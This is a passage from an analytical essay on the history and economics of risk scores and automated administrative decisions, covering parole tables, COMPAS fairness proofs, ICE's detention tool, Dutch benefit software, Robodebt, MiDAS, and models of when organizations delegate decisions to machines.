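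Hoffman and Beck left out some predictive items because they were rare or overlapped with other items. They dropped others, such as arrests that did not lead to a conviction, on ethical grounds. This sacrificed some information to avoid holding an accusation against someone no court had found guilty. Every examiner who later used the score adopted this value judgment, probably without thinking about it.

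They kept other items that are open to a similar objection, since poverty can make it harder to finish school or find work. A later seven-item version that Harcourt describes dropped schooling and living arrangements, and a six-item version summarized by the State of Connecticut also left out employment. Hoffman (1983), in *Screening for Risk*, compared the 1981 revision with its predecessor on validity, stability, reliability, simplicity and ethical concerns. Harcourt notes that as the lists got shorter, predictions came to depend mainly on a person's criminal record.

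Hoffman and Beck also had to choose how to define success. They counted a case as a failure if the person received a new sentence of 60 days or more, absconded, or went back to prison for breaking the conditions of release. A person who missed too many appointments could count the same as one who committed a robbery. People released without supervision had no conditions to break, so this definition made supervised people look riskier. Hoffman and Beck knew this but thought ignoring such violations would create a worse bias in the other direction.

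### From a score to a decision

Even a perfectly calibrated score, one where 30% of the people rated at 30% do reoffend, does not tell a board whom to release. The board also needs a threshold, which it can work out in the same way as the insurer did for back injections. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, which here means holding someone who would not have reoffended, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, which means releasing someone who does. If p is the probability that a prisoner will reoffend, the board should hold him when

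p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a board has 1,000 prisoners, of whom 400 have a 10% risk of reoffending, 400 have a 30% risk and 200 have a 60% risk. If it considers a wrongful release and a wrongful detention equally bad, it should detain anyone whose risk is above 50%. It holds the 200 riskiest prisoners, of whom 80 would not have reoffended, and 160 of the 800 it releases reoffend. If it considers a wrongful release four times as bad as a wrongful detention, the threshold falls to 20%. It then holds 600 prisoners, of whom 360 would not have reoffended, and 40 of the 400 it releases reoffend. With the same predictions, the change in values prevents 120 people from reoffending and keeps 280 more people in prison who would not have reoffended.

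The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. He was writing about trials, but a parole board that applied his ratio to its predictions would set its threshold at 10/11, or about 91%, and release all 1,000 prisoners.

Hoffman and Beck wrote that "the fairest policy is the one which makes the fewest errors overall". This principle is not neutral, because it treats releasing someone who fails and refusing someone who would have succeeded as equally bad. It implies that a board should refuse release only when the chance of failure is above 50%. Even in their lowest-scoring category, only about 45% of people failed. A board that followed this principle and used the four categories only to choose between release and refusal would have released everyone.

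The federal board instead combined the score's four risk categories with six levels of offence severity in a grid, and each cell gave the usual range of time to serve. A prisoner with a poor score could expect to serve longer than one with a good score for an equally serious offence. To prevent some failures, the board therefore held some people longer who would have succeeded, but nobody had to state how much weight it gave to preventing failures. Examiners could depart from the range if they explained why and another examiner approved. They could also replace the score with their own assessment if they justified it in writing.

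### How well boards and formulas predicted

If experienced board members could predict better than a nine-item list, the case against the list would be strong. Carroll, Wiener and colleagues (1982), in *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making*, tested this in Pennsylvania. They collected 1,035 parole decisions from 1977 and 1978. Right after interviewing each prisoner, a board member filled in a questionnaire on topics including the risk of future crime and the prospects for supervision. They then checked how 838 of the prisoners had done a year after release. About a quarter had failed by the board's definition, and 10.5% had been convicted of a new crime.

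The board members' predictions were almost unrelated to these outcomes. The researchers compared seven judgments, including recommendations by prison staff and case analysts, with four measures of failure. None of the judgments significantly predicted any of the measures, and the largest correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The board had ultimately denied parole to only 42 of the 946 prisoners in the follow-up, which weakens a common objection to such studies, that nobody can test a board's most confident predictions because it keeps the people it fears most in prison.

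Board members had some ability to tell who might commit a serious crime. Among the 88 parolees convicted of new crimes, those whom the interviewers had considered more assaultive tended to commit worse ones. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the interviewers went wrong by relying on conduct in prison. Prisoners who broke prison rules were more likely to break parole rules but not to commit crimes. The interviewers also had only five to ten minutes to read a typical file.

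The formulas that Carroll and colleagues built did slightly better than the board. Their correlations with the various outcomes ranged from 0.18 to 0.26, and they made no more correct predictions than someone who assumed that every parolee would succeed. But this count again treats both errors as equally bad, so a score can be useful without improving it. In Hoffman and Beck's test, people in the worst category failed about five times as often as people in the best, though most people in both categories succeeded. A board with a threshold of 20% would have good reason to want the score, because it would treat the two groups differently.

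### Why the tables took forty years to spread

Illinois began using Burgess's table in 1932 and 1933, and its legislature paid for sociologists and actuaries to apply and improve it. By 1961, according to Harcourt, only one other state used statistical prediction in parole decisions. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment* dates the wider spread of such tools to the 1970s and 1980s. The method required little more than addition, so mathematical difficulty cannot explain the delay.

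According to Harcourt, officials had wanted to predict criminal behaviour since the start of the century but could not afford to do it properly. In the mid-1920s, a supervisor and three assistants were responsible for parole decisions in a system with more than 7,000 prisoners. They spent two or three minutes with each prisoner whose case they reviewed, and the files were so disordered that a researcher could need up to three days to sort and read one. Nobody could have computed a reliable score from those files as part of the daily work. Illinois adopted the table only after it had expanded the board to ten members in 1927. This timing suggests that saving labour was not the main purpose, because the board would then have wanted a table most when it was most overworked.

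The shortage of money explains the next thirty years less well. Hoffman and Beck reported that their score took little time and no special skill to compute. To build it, though, clerks had to code more than sixty facts about each of almost 2,500 people, and the researchers needed a federal grant. Other states may have been unwilling to pay for that, but they could have built something smaller, as Burgess had. Few seem to have thought it worth the effort.

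Outside criticism helps to explain why parole boards changed their minds, much as Porter's thesis about distrust would predict. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) describes the scandal that led to Burgess's study. In 1926, prisoners killed a deputy warden during an escape, and police then found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours. The governor appointed a commission to limit the damage, and Burgess developed his table for its report. Half a century later, Carroll and colleagues described parole guidelines as a response to complaints that boards were arbitrary, inconsistent and inaccurate. Some boards were also trying to avoid abolition. Maine abolished parole in 1975, and Illinois followed later in the decade.

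The guidelines also made a score more useful to a board facing criticism. Board members can ignore a table that only shows how often similar prisoners have failed. The federal grid made the score part of the default decision and required anyone who departed from it to give reasons. The board could then show critics that it treated similar prisoners alike. Distrust fits the timing of both episodes better than cost does, but it doesn't explain why parole boards in other states, many of them just as badly run in the 1920s, did not face the same pressure.

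Stevenson and Cox trace risk scoring to eugenic criminology, the belief that people with inborn defects commit most crime and that the state should confine them so they can neither offend nor have children. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and the factors in his score included "mental age" and nationality. Almost all of the factors described the prisoner as he was at sentencing, so the score could hardly show whether prison had reformed him. Clark Tibbitts, who had assisted Burgess, produced a version in which being Black counted against a prisoner.

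The case against Burgess himself is partly circumstantial. Most of his work concerned cities and social conditions, and Stevenson and Cox acknowledge that many educated people of his time shared eugenic beliefs. They also reject the idea that a tool should be condemned just because it has a bad origin. Eugenics also does not explain why scores took so long to spread, because they became widespread only after eugenics had lost its respectability.

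Their history is more convincing about what officials do with a high score. Stevenson and Cox imagine leaving a starving person alone with someone else's sandwich. The risk of theft is high, but the sensible response is to feed the person. Officials cannot tell from a score of 60% whether the risk comes from someone's character or their circumstances, and a board that can only hold or release people will tend to treat it as character. This choice now affects far more people than parole applicants. Stevenson and Cox report that more than 1,000 US counties use risk scores in bail and pretrial detention decisions, and at least 27 states use them in sentencing.

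### Credit scoring

Lenders had a simpler reason to adopt scores, because better predictions directly increased their profits. Fair, Isaac and Company, founded in California in 1956, sold lenders formulas that awarded points for facts about an applicant, much as Burgess had done for prisoners. In 1989 it introduced a general score based on credit bureau records, so lenders no longer needed their own formulas.

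A lender's threshold comes from the same equation as the parole board's. If a lender earns $100 on a loan that is repaid and loses $900 on a default, it should refuse anyone whose risk of default exceeds 100 / (100 + 900), or 10%. A lender can estimate both amounts from its accounts, whereas a parole board has no accounts that show the harm done by a year of needless imprisonment. But the $100 is only the lender's lost profit and does not include the harm to an applicant who would have repaid and now cannot buy a car to get to work. The lender also never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, just as a parole board never learns which of the people it held would have stayed out of trouble.

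Distrust played some part in lending too. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex and marital status, and Congress added race, age and other characteristics in 1976. A lender accused of prejudice could defend a formula more easily than a loan officer's impression. The rules under the Act even let statistically sound scoring systems use age in ways that loan officers could not. But lenders had been buying scores for more than fifteen years before the Act, so profit better explains why they started.

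### Why a score cannot be fair in every sense

In 2016 ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in Broward County, Florida. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had labelled Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be true. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect, a score that means the same thing for both groups cannot also have equal error rates for them.

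The 1,000 prisoners from the earlier example can show why. Suppose they are group A, and group B is the same size, with 200 people at 10% risk, 400 at 30% and 400 at 60%. The board uses a threshold of 50% for everyone. Of the people it holds in each group, 60% would have reoffended, so the score means the same thing in both groups. But in group A the board wrongly holds 80 of the 720 people who would not have reoffended, or 11%. In group B it wrongly holds 160 of 620, or 26%, which is more than twice the rate in group A.

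The general proof is short. Let r be the share of a group that would reoffend, FNR the share of those people whom the board misses, and PPV the share of the people it holds who would have reoffended. The board correctly holds a fraction r × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each person it holds correctly, it holds (1 − PPV) / PPV people wrongly. Dividing the number wrongly held by the number who would not have reoffended gives the false positive rate:

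FPR = [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different values of r, their false positive rates must differ, unless the board wrongly detains nobody or catches nobody who would reoffend. The board could equalize the false positive rates by raising the threshold for group B, but then it would release some people in group B while holding people in group A who were no more dangerous.

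Removing race from the score does not solve this. According to Harcourt, California's first parole score used race as one of its four factors. Modern tools leave it out, but Stevenson and Cox point out that many of the remaining factors correlate strongly with it. The recorded rates are also questionable, because an arrest depends on where police look as well as on what a person did. Better records might narrow the gap between two groups, but as long as a gap remains, someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

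### The immigration detention tool

Since 2012, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used an automated tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend whether to detain people it may deport. The tool scores each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, and a grid turns the two scores into a recommendation. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, obtained the tool's rules after years of requests and a lawsuit. They also asked for evidence for the choice of factors and weights, but received none.

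An agency can easily move a threshold. In January 2014 ICE lowered the top of the low-danger range from four points to three and the start of the high-danger range from twelve to nine. Two traffic offences in the past five years were now enough to put someone in the medium range and rule out a recommendation of release. ICE also made it easier to qualify as a low flight risk, especially for people with family and other local ties. It told its field offices about the changes by e-mail. According to Evans and Koulish, ICE wanted supervisors to override the tool less often, which means it was adjusting the thresholds to fit its officers' existing habits.

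A year later ICE stopped counting most traffic offences as a danger but added 14 flight-risk points for anyone who had entered without authorization after January 1, 2014, a date taken from the Obama administration's enforcement priorities. Evans and Koulish argue that what was still called a risk score now largely reflected policy.

In 2017 ICE stopped the tool from recommending release, however low a person's scores were. Journalists reported the change the following year, and Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, confirms it. The tool could still recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. Accounts differ on whether it could also recommend bond, which lets a detained person go free after paying a deposit. The Intercept (2020) reported that ICE had removed that option in 2015, but the agency said in a statement quoted in Vice's *ICE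 Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* that the tool could still make recommendations on bond eligibility.

In the formula, a tool that never recommends release, however low the risk, has a threshold of zero for that recommendation, as if needless detention did no harm. Officers could still release people, but Hausman, who used the suddenness of the change to isolate its effect, found that releases fell by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who went against a recommendation to detain.

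This is better evidence than the figure in the 2018 complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, which quoted a news report that detentions of immigrants with no criminal history had tripled to more than 43,000 in 2017. The government was also arresting more such people that year, so the tool can account for only part of the increase. In addition, *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020) found that some officers began departing from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, four months before ICE changed it.

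ICE said it had removed the recommendation to fit an executive order on border security, according to Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention*. The order was public, but the change to the tool became widely known only when Reuters reported it in 2018. Evans and Koulish found that ICE did not show the tool's results to the people it detained, their lawyers or the immigration judges who reviewed its decisions.

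## Replacing officials' discretion with rules and software

ICE officers could still release someone whom the tool would have detained, although they did so less often after 2017. Other agencies have removed the officer from the decision. Discretion is an official's freedom to decide a case on its particulars, for example by accepting a late form because the applicant was in hospital. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that "street-level bureaucrats", the officials who deal directly with the public, make so many of these choices that in practice they make the policy. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how two Dutch agencies took discretion away from these officials over about thirty years.

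They divide the change into three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official decides each case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through a computer that proposes or makes most of the decisions. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles ordinary cases from beginning to end, and the software's designers have the most influence over the outcome.

### Student grants and traffic fines

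Officials at the Dutch State Student Grants Department once decided whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. They had to estimate the income of parents who ran small shops and kept no proper accounts. They knew many of the students and sometimes called to ask how they were doing. They could also be arbitrary. One woman got less than a man would have because she could sew her own clothes. After seeing a student arrive by car, the head of the department decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

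The department got its first computers in the mid-1960s and used them mainly to store records and print decisions. A computer can print standard letters only if someone has sorted the possible decisions into categories. Officials must then assess every case by those categories, which determines what facts they collect. Automating one step therefore forced the department to standardize the steps before it. By the early 1980s the computer proposed each decision, and officials did little more than press a button to accept it. A 1986 law set out the assessment in great detail. From then on clerks typed in the students' forms and the computer decided, and nobody looked at a student's circumstances unless the student lodged a formal objection. In the late 1990s the clerks began to disappear too, as students entered their own data and the system took incomes directly from the tax authorities.

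Traffic fines changed much faster. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could give a warning or a ticket, depending partly on the impression the driver made. If the driver didn't pay, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge could later ask why the driver had been speeding and whether anyone had been in danger. In 1990 the government moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a computer network to process them. Cameras photographed the licence plates, police staff entered the data, and a central agency's computer sent out fixed fines, which at first did not include the agency's telephone number. Prosecutors had sometimes reduced a fine when a driver could show that a traffic sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this.

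Porter's thesis about distrust explains the Dutch cases less well than it explains the Army engineers. In *Automated Discretion*, a follow-up to the earlier study, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) note that until the end of the 1980s Dutch officials faced no independent administrative judge, few audits and hardly any outside scrutiny. By then the grants department had been automating for more than twenty years. Its number of applicants was growing, and each improvement in its computers created a reason for the next. Bovens and Zouridis think this kind of change is most likely where a central agency handles many similar cases under laws that take the form "if this, then that", and where efficiency-minded managers back the lawyers and system designers. These conditions all make automation cheaper, and none depends on distrust from outside the agency.

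### What the designers decide

Automation shifts the work of interpreting the law to software designers, who never meet the applicants. They choose how to define vague terms, which data to use and which systems to connect. For example, the designers of the student grant system had to turn the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their reading of the law. Like a mistaken threshold, such a misreading affects every case to which the software applies it.

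By 2014 software was making 77% of Dutch decisions on child benefit. Software also settled about 90% of the 11 million income tax returns filed each year. Officials handled the rest, which included possible fraud and births abroad, where the data were missing or the law was too expensive to turn into code. The software therefore determined which cases a person would see, much as a risk threshold does. Ministers and senior managers still had to approve changes to these systems, but managers probably had little control over the decision rules. Both systems had grown by additions over many years, and Zouridis and colleagues found that even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the process.

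Officials kept some of their discretion. Zouridis and colleagues cite research on inspectors who did so by behaving strategically, and they note that staff who enter the data can adjust it to get the result they want. Another study they cite concluded that computers had hidden discretion rather than moved it. The 2002 account of the change was therefore too simple. Hidden discretion is also harder to oversee, because a supervisor or judge can ask for reasons when an official openly waives a rule, but not when the official has quietly typed in a different number.

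### A disability grid on paper

An agency can remove much of this discretion without a computer. US Social Security pays disability benefits to people who cannot do any substantial work that exists in the national economy, given their age, education and experience. Some severe conditions qualify automatically. For other applicants who can no longer do their old job, someone has to decide whether they could do a different one. Until 1978 the agency relied on vocational experts, who testified about suitable jobs at each hearing. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), critics often complained that these experts treated similar people differently. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 83-47* (1983) recounts that state agencies applied their written guidelines irregularly and that Congress asked for clearer standards. Distrust therefore played a larger part here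 than in the Dutch cases, though the huge caseload also mattered.

The agency replaced much of this testimony with a set of tables known as the grid. An official first decides which level of work the claimant can still do (sedentary, light or medium), then uses the table for that level to find the row that matches the claimant's age, education and work history. The row gives the answer, "disabled" or "not disabled". The Social Security Administration's *The Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024), a page from the manual its staff use today, gives greater consistency as the purpose of the tables. When the agency drew them up, it had identified about 2,500 unskilled occupations across the three levels, of which about 200 were sedentary.

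Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid born in Panama, applied for benefits in 1979 because of a bad back and high blood pressure. The judge at her hearing found that she could still do light work. She was 52, had a limited education, had done only unskilled jobs and could read English fairly well. The table's row for such a person gave the result "not disabled". If she had been 55, the result would have been "disabled". The cut-off is a value judgment about how old people should be before the country stops expecting them to start again in a new occupation, because no study of the labour market could show that a maid's prospects collapse at exactly 55.

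A federal appeals court ruled for Campbell because the agency had not named any particular jobs she could do, so she had nothing specific to dispute. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1983. It reasoned that deciding what a claimant can do requires an individual hearing, but that the agency can settle what jobs exist once, in a general rule, because the answer is the same for everybody. The Court called the need for efficiency "self-evident," noting that people had filed about 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal year 1981 and that more than a quarter of a million of them needed a hearing.

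The ruling preserved more discretion than this suggests, because the Court also relied on the grid's exceptions. Judges were not to apply the age categories mechanically in borderline cases or use a row that described the claimant inaccurately. Claimants could present evidence that the grid did not fit them, and the judge could then set it aside.

### Equal treatment and lost particulars

Equal treatment is the best argument for all these systems. Software cannot see who arrived by car, and it will not pay a woman less because she can sew unless someone programs it to. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson on similar agencies, which found that decisions complied with the law much more often when an expert system fully supported them. Speed also matters, especially to people who need the money, because waiting months for a decision can do as much harm as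 a refusal.

Groothuis and Svensson also found that most errors occurred where the expert system covered only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily for the rest. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that screen-level bureaucracy may therefore be the worst of the three arrangements. If they are right, an agency cannot fix a bad system just by assigning an official to oversee it, and laws that require human review may achieve little if the reviewer mostly accepts the system's output.

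The argument against fixed rules is that people with the same recorded facts may be in very different situations. In the early 1980s the Social Security Administration tested how much appearing in person mattered in disability hearings. It took a sample of cases, removed everything the judges had learned from seeing the claimant in person, and gave the files to other judges. The original judges had approved more than 60% of the claims, but the new ones approved 46%. When the files also lacked all the evidence added after the state agency's last decision before the hearing, the rate fell to 31%.

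The drop from 60% to 46% shows that losing details of a case can change many outcomes, even when experienced judges decide and have the rest of the file. It does not prove that the original judges were more accurate. Seeing the claimants may have revealed pain or confusion that a file could not convey, or it may only have made the judges more sympathetic. The test did not concern the grid specifically, but the rows of a table contain much less information than the files those judges used.

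### Four systems that replaced the legal question

Four later systems had a worse problem than the failure of rigid rules to account for unusual people. They applied a different test from the one set by law, so they could be wrong even about ordinary people.

Australia's version became known as Robodebt. Welfare payments there depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually showed only a yearly total. Before 2015, officials who found a mismatch between these records and a person's own reports treated it as a reason to investigate, for instance by obtaining payslips. Under the new system, the government asked the person to explain the mismatch online. If the person could not, or did not reply, the software spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and claimed benefits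 for the second half while correctly reporting no income. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so this person would appear to have hidden A$13,000 of income.

Officials had carried out about 20,000 of these checks a year, and at its peak the automated system started about that many each week. The government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, it conceded that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The court objected to the rule itself, so clearer letters or more careful review would not have made the debts valid. The government stopped raising debts on averages alone and agreed to repay about A$750 million. In 2023 a royal commission found that government lawyers had warned about the method before the program began. After 2019 officials again needed evidence to answer the original legal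 question of how much a person had earned in each fortnight.

Under Michigan law, unemployment fraud meant knowingly misleading the state's unemployment agency. From 2013, the agency used a system called MiDAS to flag conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, with ten days to answer. If the claimant didn't reply, the system could make a finding of fraud, in effect treating the lack of a reply as evidence of intent. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount.

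MiDAS falsely accused tens of thousands of people, and the state's own review found that 93% of the findings the software made alone were wrong, according to the Overlap Podcast's *Digital Qualified Immunity* (2026). Where staff had taken some part, about 44% of the findings were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but the 44% rate suggests that many staff were approving what they saw on the screen.

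The courts objected mainly to the procedure. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that, if the claimants' account was true, the state had taken their money without proper notice or a chance to respond. The state later paid $20 million to settle another case. By then the agency had stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases by itself and had returned the final decision to staff, but it kept using the software for years afterwards.

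In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care the state's Medicaid program would give to elderly and disabled people. From 2016, nurses still visited and asked the questions, but a formula used the answers to place each person in a group with a fixed number of hours. Nearly half of the program's roughly 8,000 recipients lost hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse could not change the result. Kevin De Liban, the legal aid lawyer who challenged the formula, found that an amputee's form recorded no foot problems because the foot was missing.

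A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the state's letters did not adequately explain why people's hours had changed. In 2018 a state judge blocked the formula altogether because, as the Overlap Podcast puts it, "nobody was told the rules changed". The software also mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy, but the judge ruled on procedure, not on these errors, so the state could try again. In 2019 it introduced a different assessment, with standard times for tasks such as bathing and dressing, and did not restore the nurses' earlier discretion.

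South Africa's case is much larger and still undecided. The Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced during the pandemic in 2020, pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults aged 18 to 59 with almost no income. The social security agency checks applicants' bank accounts every month and compares their names with government databases. If deposits exceed R624 in a month, the software treats the applicant as having enough to live on, even if the money was a loan or belonged to a relative. Applicants can also fail because an old database still lists them as students or as receiving unemployment insurance. They could appeal but could not submit new evidence, so an appeal could do little more than repeat the original check.

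A 2021 research report that the applicants cited in court estimated that the government was wrongly rejecting 4.5 million of the 13 million people who qualified. New regulations in April 2022 required people to apply online and made the bank check decisive whenever the two checks disagreed. Within a month, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley, in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), attributes the fall to the digital process. But the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350, which must explain part of the fall.

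In *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) ruled that "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and that the software was therefore measuring the wrong thing. A one-off deposit, he held, is neither income nor financial support. He struck down the bank and database checks, the online-only rule and the ban on new evidence in appeals. The Treasury had defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income available and as a protection against fraud. Twala accepted that a program this large carries a high risk of abuse, but he concluded that the government was using the checks to keep down the number of recipients. The government estimated that more than 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for 10.5 million.

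Twala also objected that the regulations gave officials "unfettered discretion" to resolve conflicts between the two checks. The weakest part of his otherwise persuasive ruling is that it left open how the agency should verify the incomes of millions of people if it could use neither these checks nor an official's unguided judgment.

The government focused on this problem when the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case in August 2026. Its lawyer said that about 15 million people were on the system and that processing them by hand would cause "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. One judge asked about people "without the means to even buy a cellphone". Jason Brickhill, representing the groups that sued, replied that in-person applications would only be an extra option for the minority who could not apply online. He argued that if the government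 wanted fewer recipients, it should change the eligibility criteria openly. The court had still not ruled by November 25 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028.

These mistakes raised or saved money in all four systems. That gave the agencies less reason to look for them, even if no one wanted the mistakes.

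### The order in which discretion disappeared

Computers first took over routine applications for Dutch student grants. Then, in 1986, officials stopped considering unusual circumstances unless a student objected. Meanwhile, the standard was changing from whether a particular student deserved help to whether the recorded figures satisfied a formula. Zouridis and colleagues report that the government now adapts laws and legal definitions where necessary to suit the software and let agencies exchange data.

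Each step in automating decisions makes the next one cheaper. Routine cases are numerous and easy to write down as rules, so automating them saves the most for the least effort. The remaining cases then look expensive by comparison, and the agency has fewer people with the experience to judge them. In the child benefit and tax systems, managers regarded individual judgments and interventions by citizens as disruptions to avoid as far as possible. Once software decides nearly everything, it also becomes tempting to change the legal standard to fit the available data, because keeping the standard would mean collecting new data about millions of people.

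Agencies do not always complete the sequence. Officials still decided almost a quarter of Dutch child benefit cases in 2014, and the American disability grid has kept its exceptions since the 1970s. Agencies also do not always follow the sequence in order. The Dutch traffic law removed exceptions and changed the standard in a single step. Robodebt and MiDAS changed the standard without a new law authorizing it, and this removed the exceptions, because a system that treats an average as proof does not consider individual circumstances. There are only a few of these cases, and most are known because they went badly, so they cannot show how often automation follows this path.

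The disability grid was as mechanical as some of the systems that courts later stopped. But the agency had published it as a rule, people could comment before it took effect, and the judge at a hearing could decline to apply it. Bovens and Zouridis recommended similar safeguards for software in 2002. They wanted parliaments to review how agencies turned laws into code, agencies to publish their decision rules, and hardship clauses to let people explain circumstances the system had no field for.

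A hardship clause works only if the agency can act on the hardships people report. In the Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied, staff sometimes could not delete a decision the agency had withdrawn. They could only attach a note that it was wrong, and by then other agencies' computers might already have used the decision to calculate the same person's other benefits.

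## When delegation pays: the costs of deciding, erring and checking

The Dutch student grants department handled a growing number of similar applications, which made software worth buying. Whether a machine is worth its price also depends on how often it goes wrong and on who suffers when it does. The rule below combines these considerations. It is a simplification made up for illustration, much cruder than the economists' models that follow. An organization delegates when

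(saving per case × number of cases) − setup cost > extra errors × harm per error × borne share

The borne share is the fraction of an error's cost that falls on the organization that made it. If an insurer wrongly refuses a treatment, the patient suffers the pain and perhaps pays the bill, while the insurer bears only the cost of any appeals, lawsuits or lost customers.

### An insurer with a million claims

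Suppose an insurer decides 1 million claims a year. A human review costs $30, a machine review costs $1, and the system costs $5 million to set up. In the first year the insurer saves $29 million on reviews, or $24 million after the setup cost. People get 5% of claims wrong and the machine gets 8% wrong, so the machine makes 30,000 more errors. If each error does $2,000 of harm, the added harm is $60 million.

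The insurer gains whenever it bears less than $24 million, or 40%, of that $60 million. If it bears 10%, it gains $18 million and everybody else loses $54 million. Society as a whole loses $36 million whatever the insurer's share, because the share only determines who pays.

Because of the setup cost, buying a system is harder to justify than keeping one. In the second year the insurer saves the full $29 million, so it gains at any borne share below about 48%. An insurer with a borne share of 45% would be wrong to buy the system, but once it had the system, it would have no financial reason to switch it off.

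Setup costs also determine how many cases an organization needs before delegation pays. If the insurer bears 20% of the cost of errors, each delegated claim saves it $29 and costs it $12 in errors, so it recovers the $5 million setup cost after about 294,000 claims. Cutting the price of a machine review from $1 to one cent would hardly change that number, but cutting the setup cost to $50,000 would reduce it to fewer than 3,000. Language models matter here mainly because a prompt can replace custom software. No agency would have commissioned a program just to judge the humanities grants, but typing a question into ChatGPT cost almost nothing.

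If the machine makes fewer errors than people, the insurer's interests no longer conflict with society's. At an error rate of 4%, delegation would save money and prevent $20 million of harm a year, and the insurer would have even more reason to delegate if it bore a large share of the harm from errors.

The example treats all errors alike, which makes the insurer's incentives look better than they are. An insurer bears nearly all the loss from a wrongful payment but perhaps a tenth of the harm from a wrongful refusal. If the two errors do equal harm, it should pay whenever the treatment is more likely than not to help. If it counts only its own losses, it will pay only when that probability is above 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 91%. Bearing only a small share of the harm can therefore distort both an organization's decision to use a machine and the threshold it gives that machine.

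### Cheap prediction and the value of judgment

The rule treats a decision as a single task. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, divide it into prediction and judgment. Prediction estimates the state of the world, such as whether a card transaction is fraudulent. Judgment, in their narrow sense, means working out the payoffs, such as how bad it is to block an honest customer or to let a thief through. They argue that recent AI has lowered the cost of prediction, and ask how this affects the value of judgment.

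Their model has two possible states of the world, a safe action with a known payoff, and a risky action whose payoff in each state is unknown until somebody works it out. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a scan reveals one of two equally common kinds of growth. Leaving the growth alone is worth 0. Removing it is worth either 10 or −10, depending on what the operation would mean for the patient, and for each kind there is a 40% chance that removal is worthwhile.

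Without further information, the doctor should leave the growth alone. Software that identifies the kind of growth doesn't help on its own, because for both kinds removal is still worse on average than leaving the growth alone. A doctor who has worked out the payoffs but cannot tell the two kinds apart will operate only if removal is right for both, which is worth 1.6 on average. A doctor with both the software and the payoffs can operate in exactly the right cases, which is worth 4, so prediction more than doubles the value of judgment.

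Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgment complement each other in this way as long as judgment is not too difficult. This does not mean that the people who now make the predictions will keep their jobs. In radiology, they ask whether the specialist who reads the scan or someone later in the process is the best person to weigh the payoffs.

The model also assumes that only people can exercise judgment. Six years later, Agrawal still held this view, saying in an interview that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*). By then officials were already letting language models do this, as they had with the humanities grants. In a later model, the same three economists conclude more cautiously that whether tools of this kind complement judgment depends on the tool (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025,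 *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*).

Even where human judgment becomes more valuable, the organization may receive little of the benefit. Better judgment about back injections mostly reduces harm to patients. An insurer that bears 10% of the harm from errors receives a tenth of the benefit of reducing it, but pays the reviewer's whole salary.

### Keeping people in charge so that they keep looking

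An organization may have a good reason to leave decisions to people even when a machine chooses better. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) argues that employees have less reason to make the effort to find things out when the AI decides, because their findings then matter only if the AI has failed to find an answer. The paper calls this falling "asleep at the wheel".

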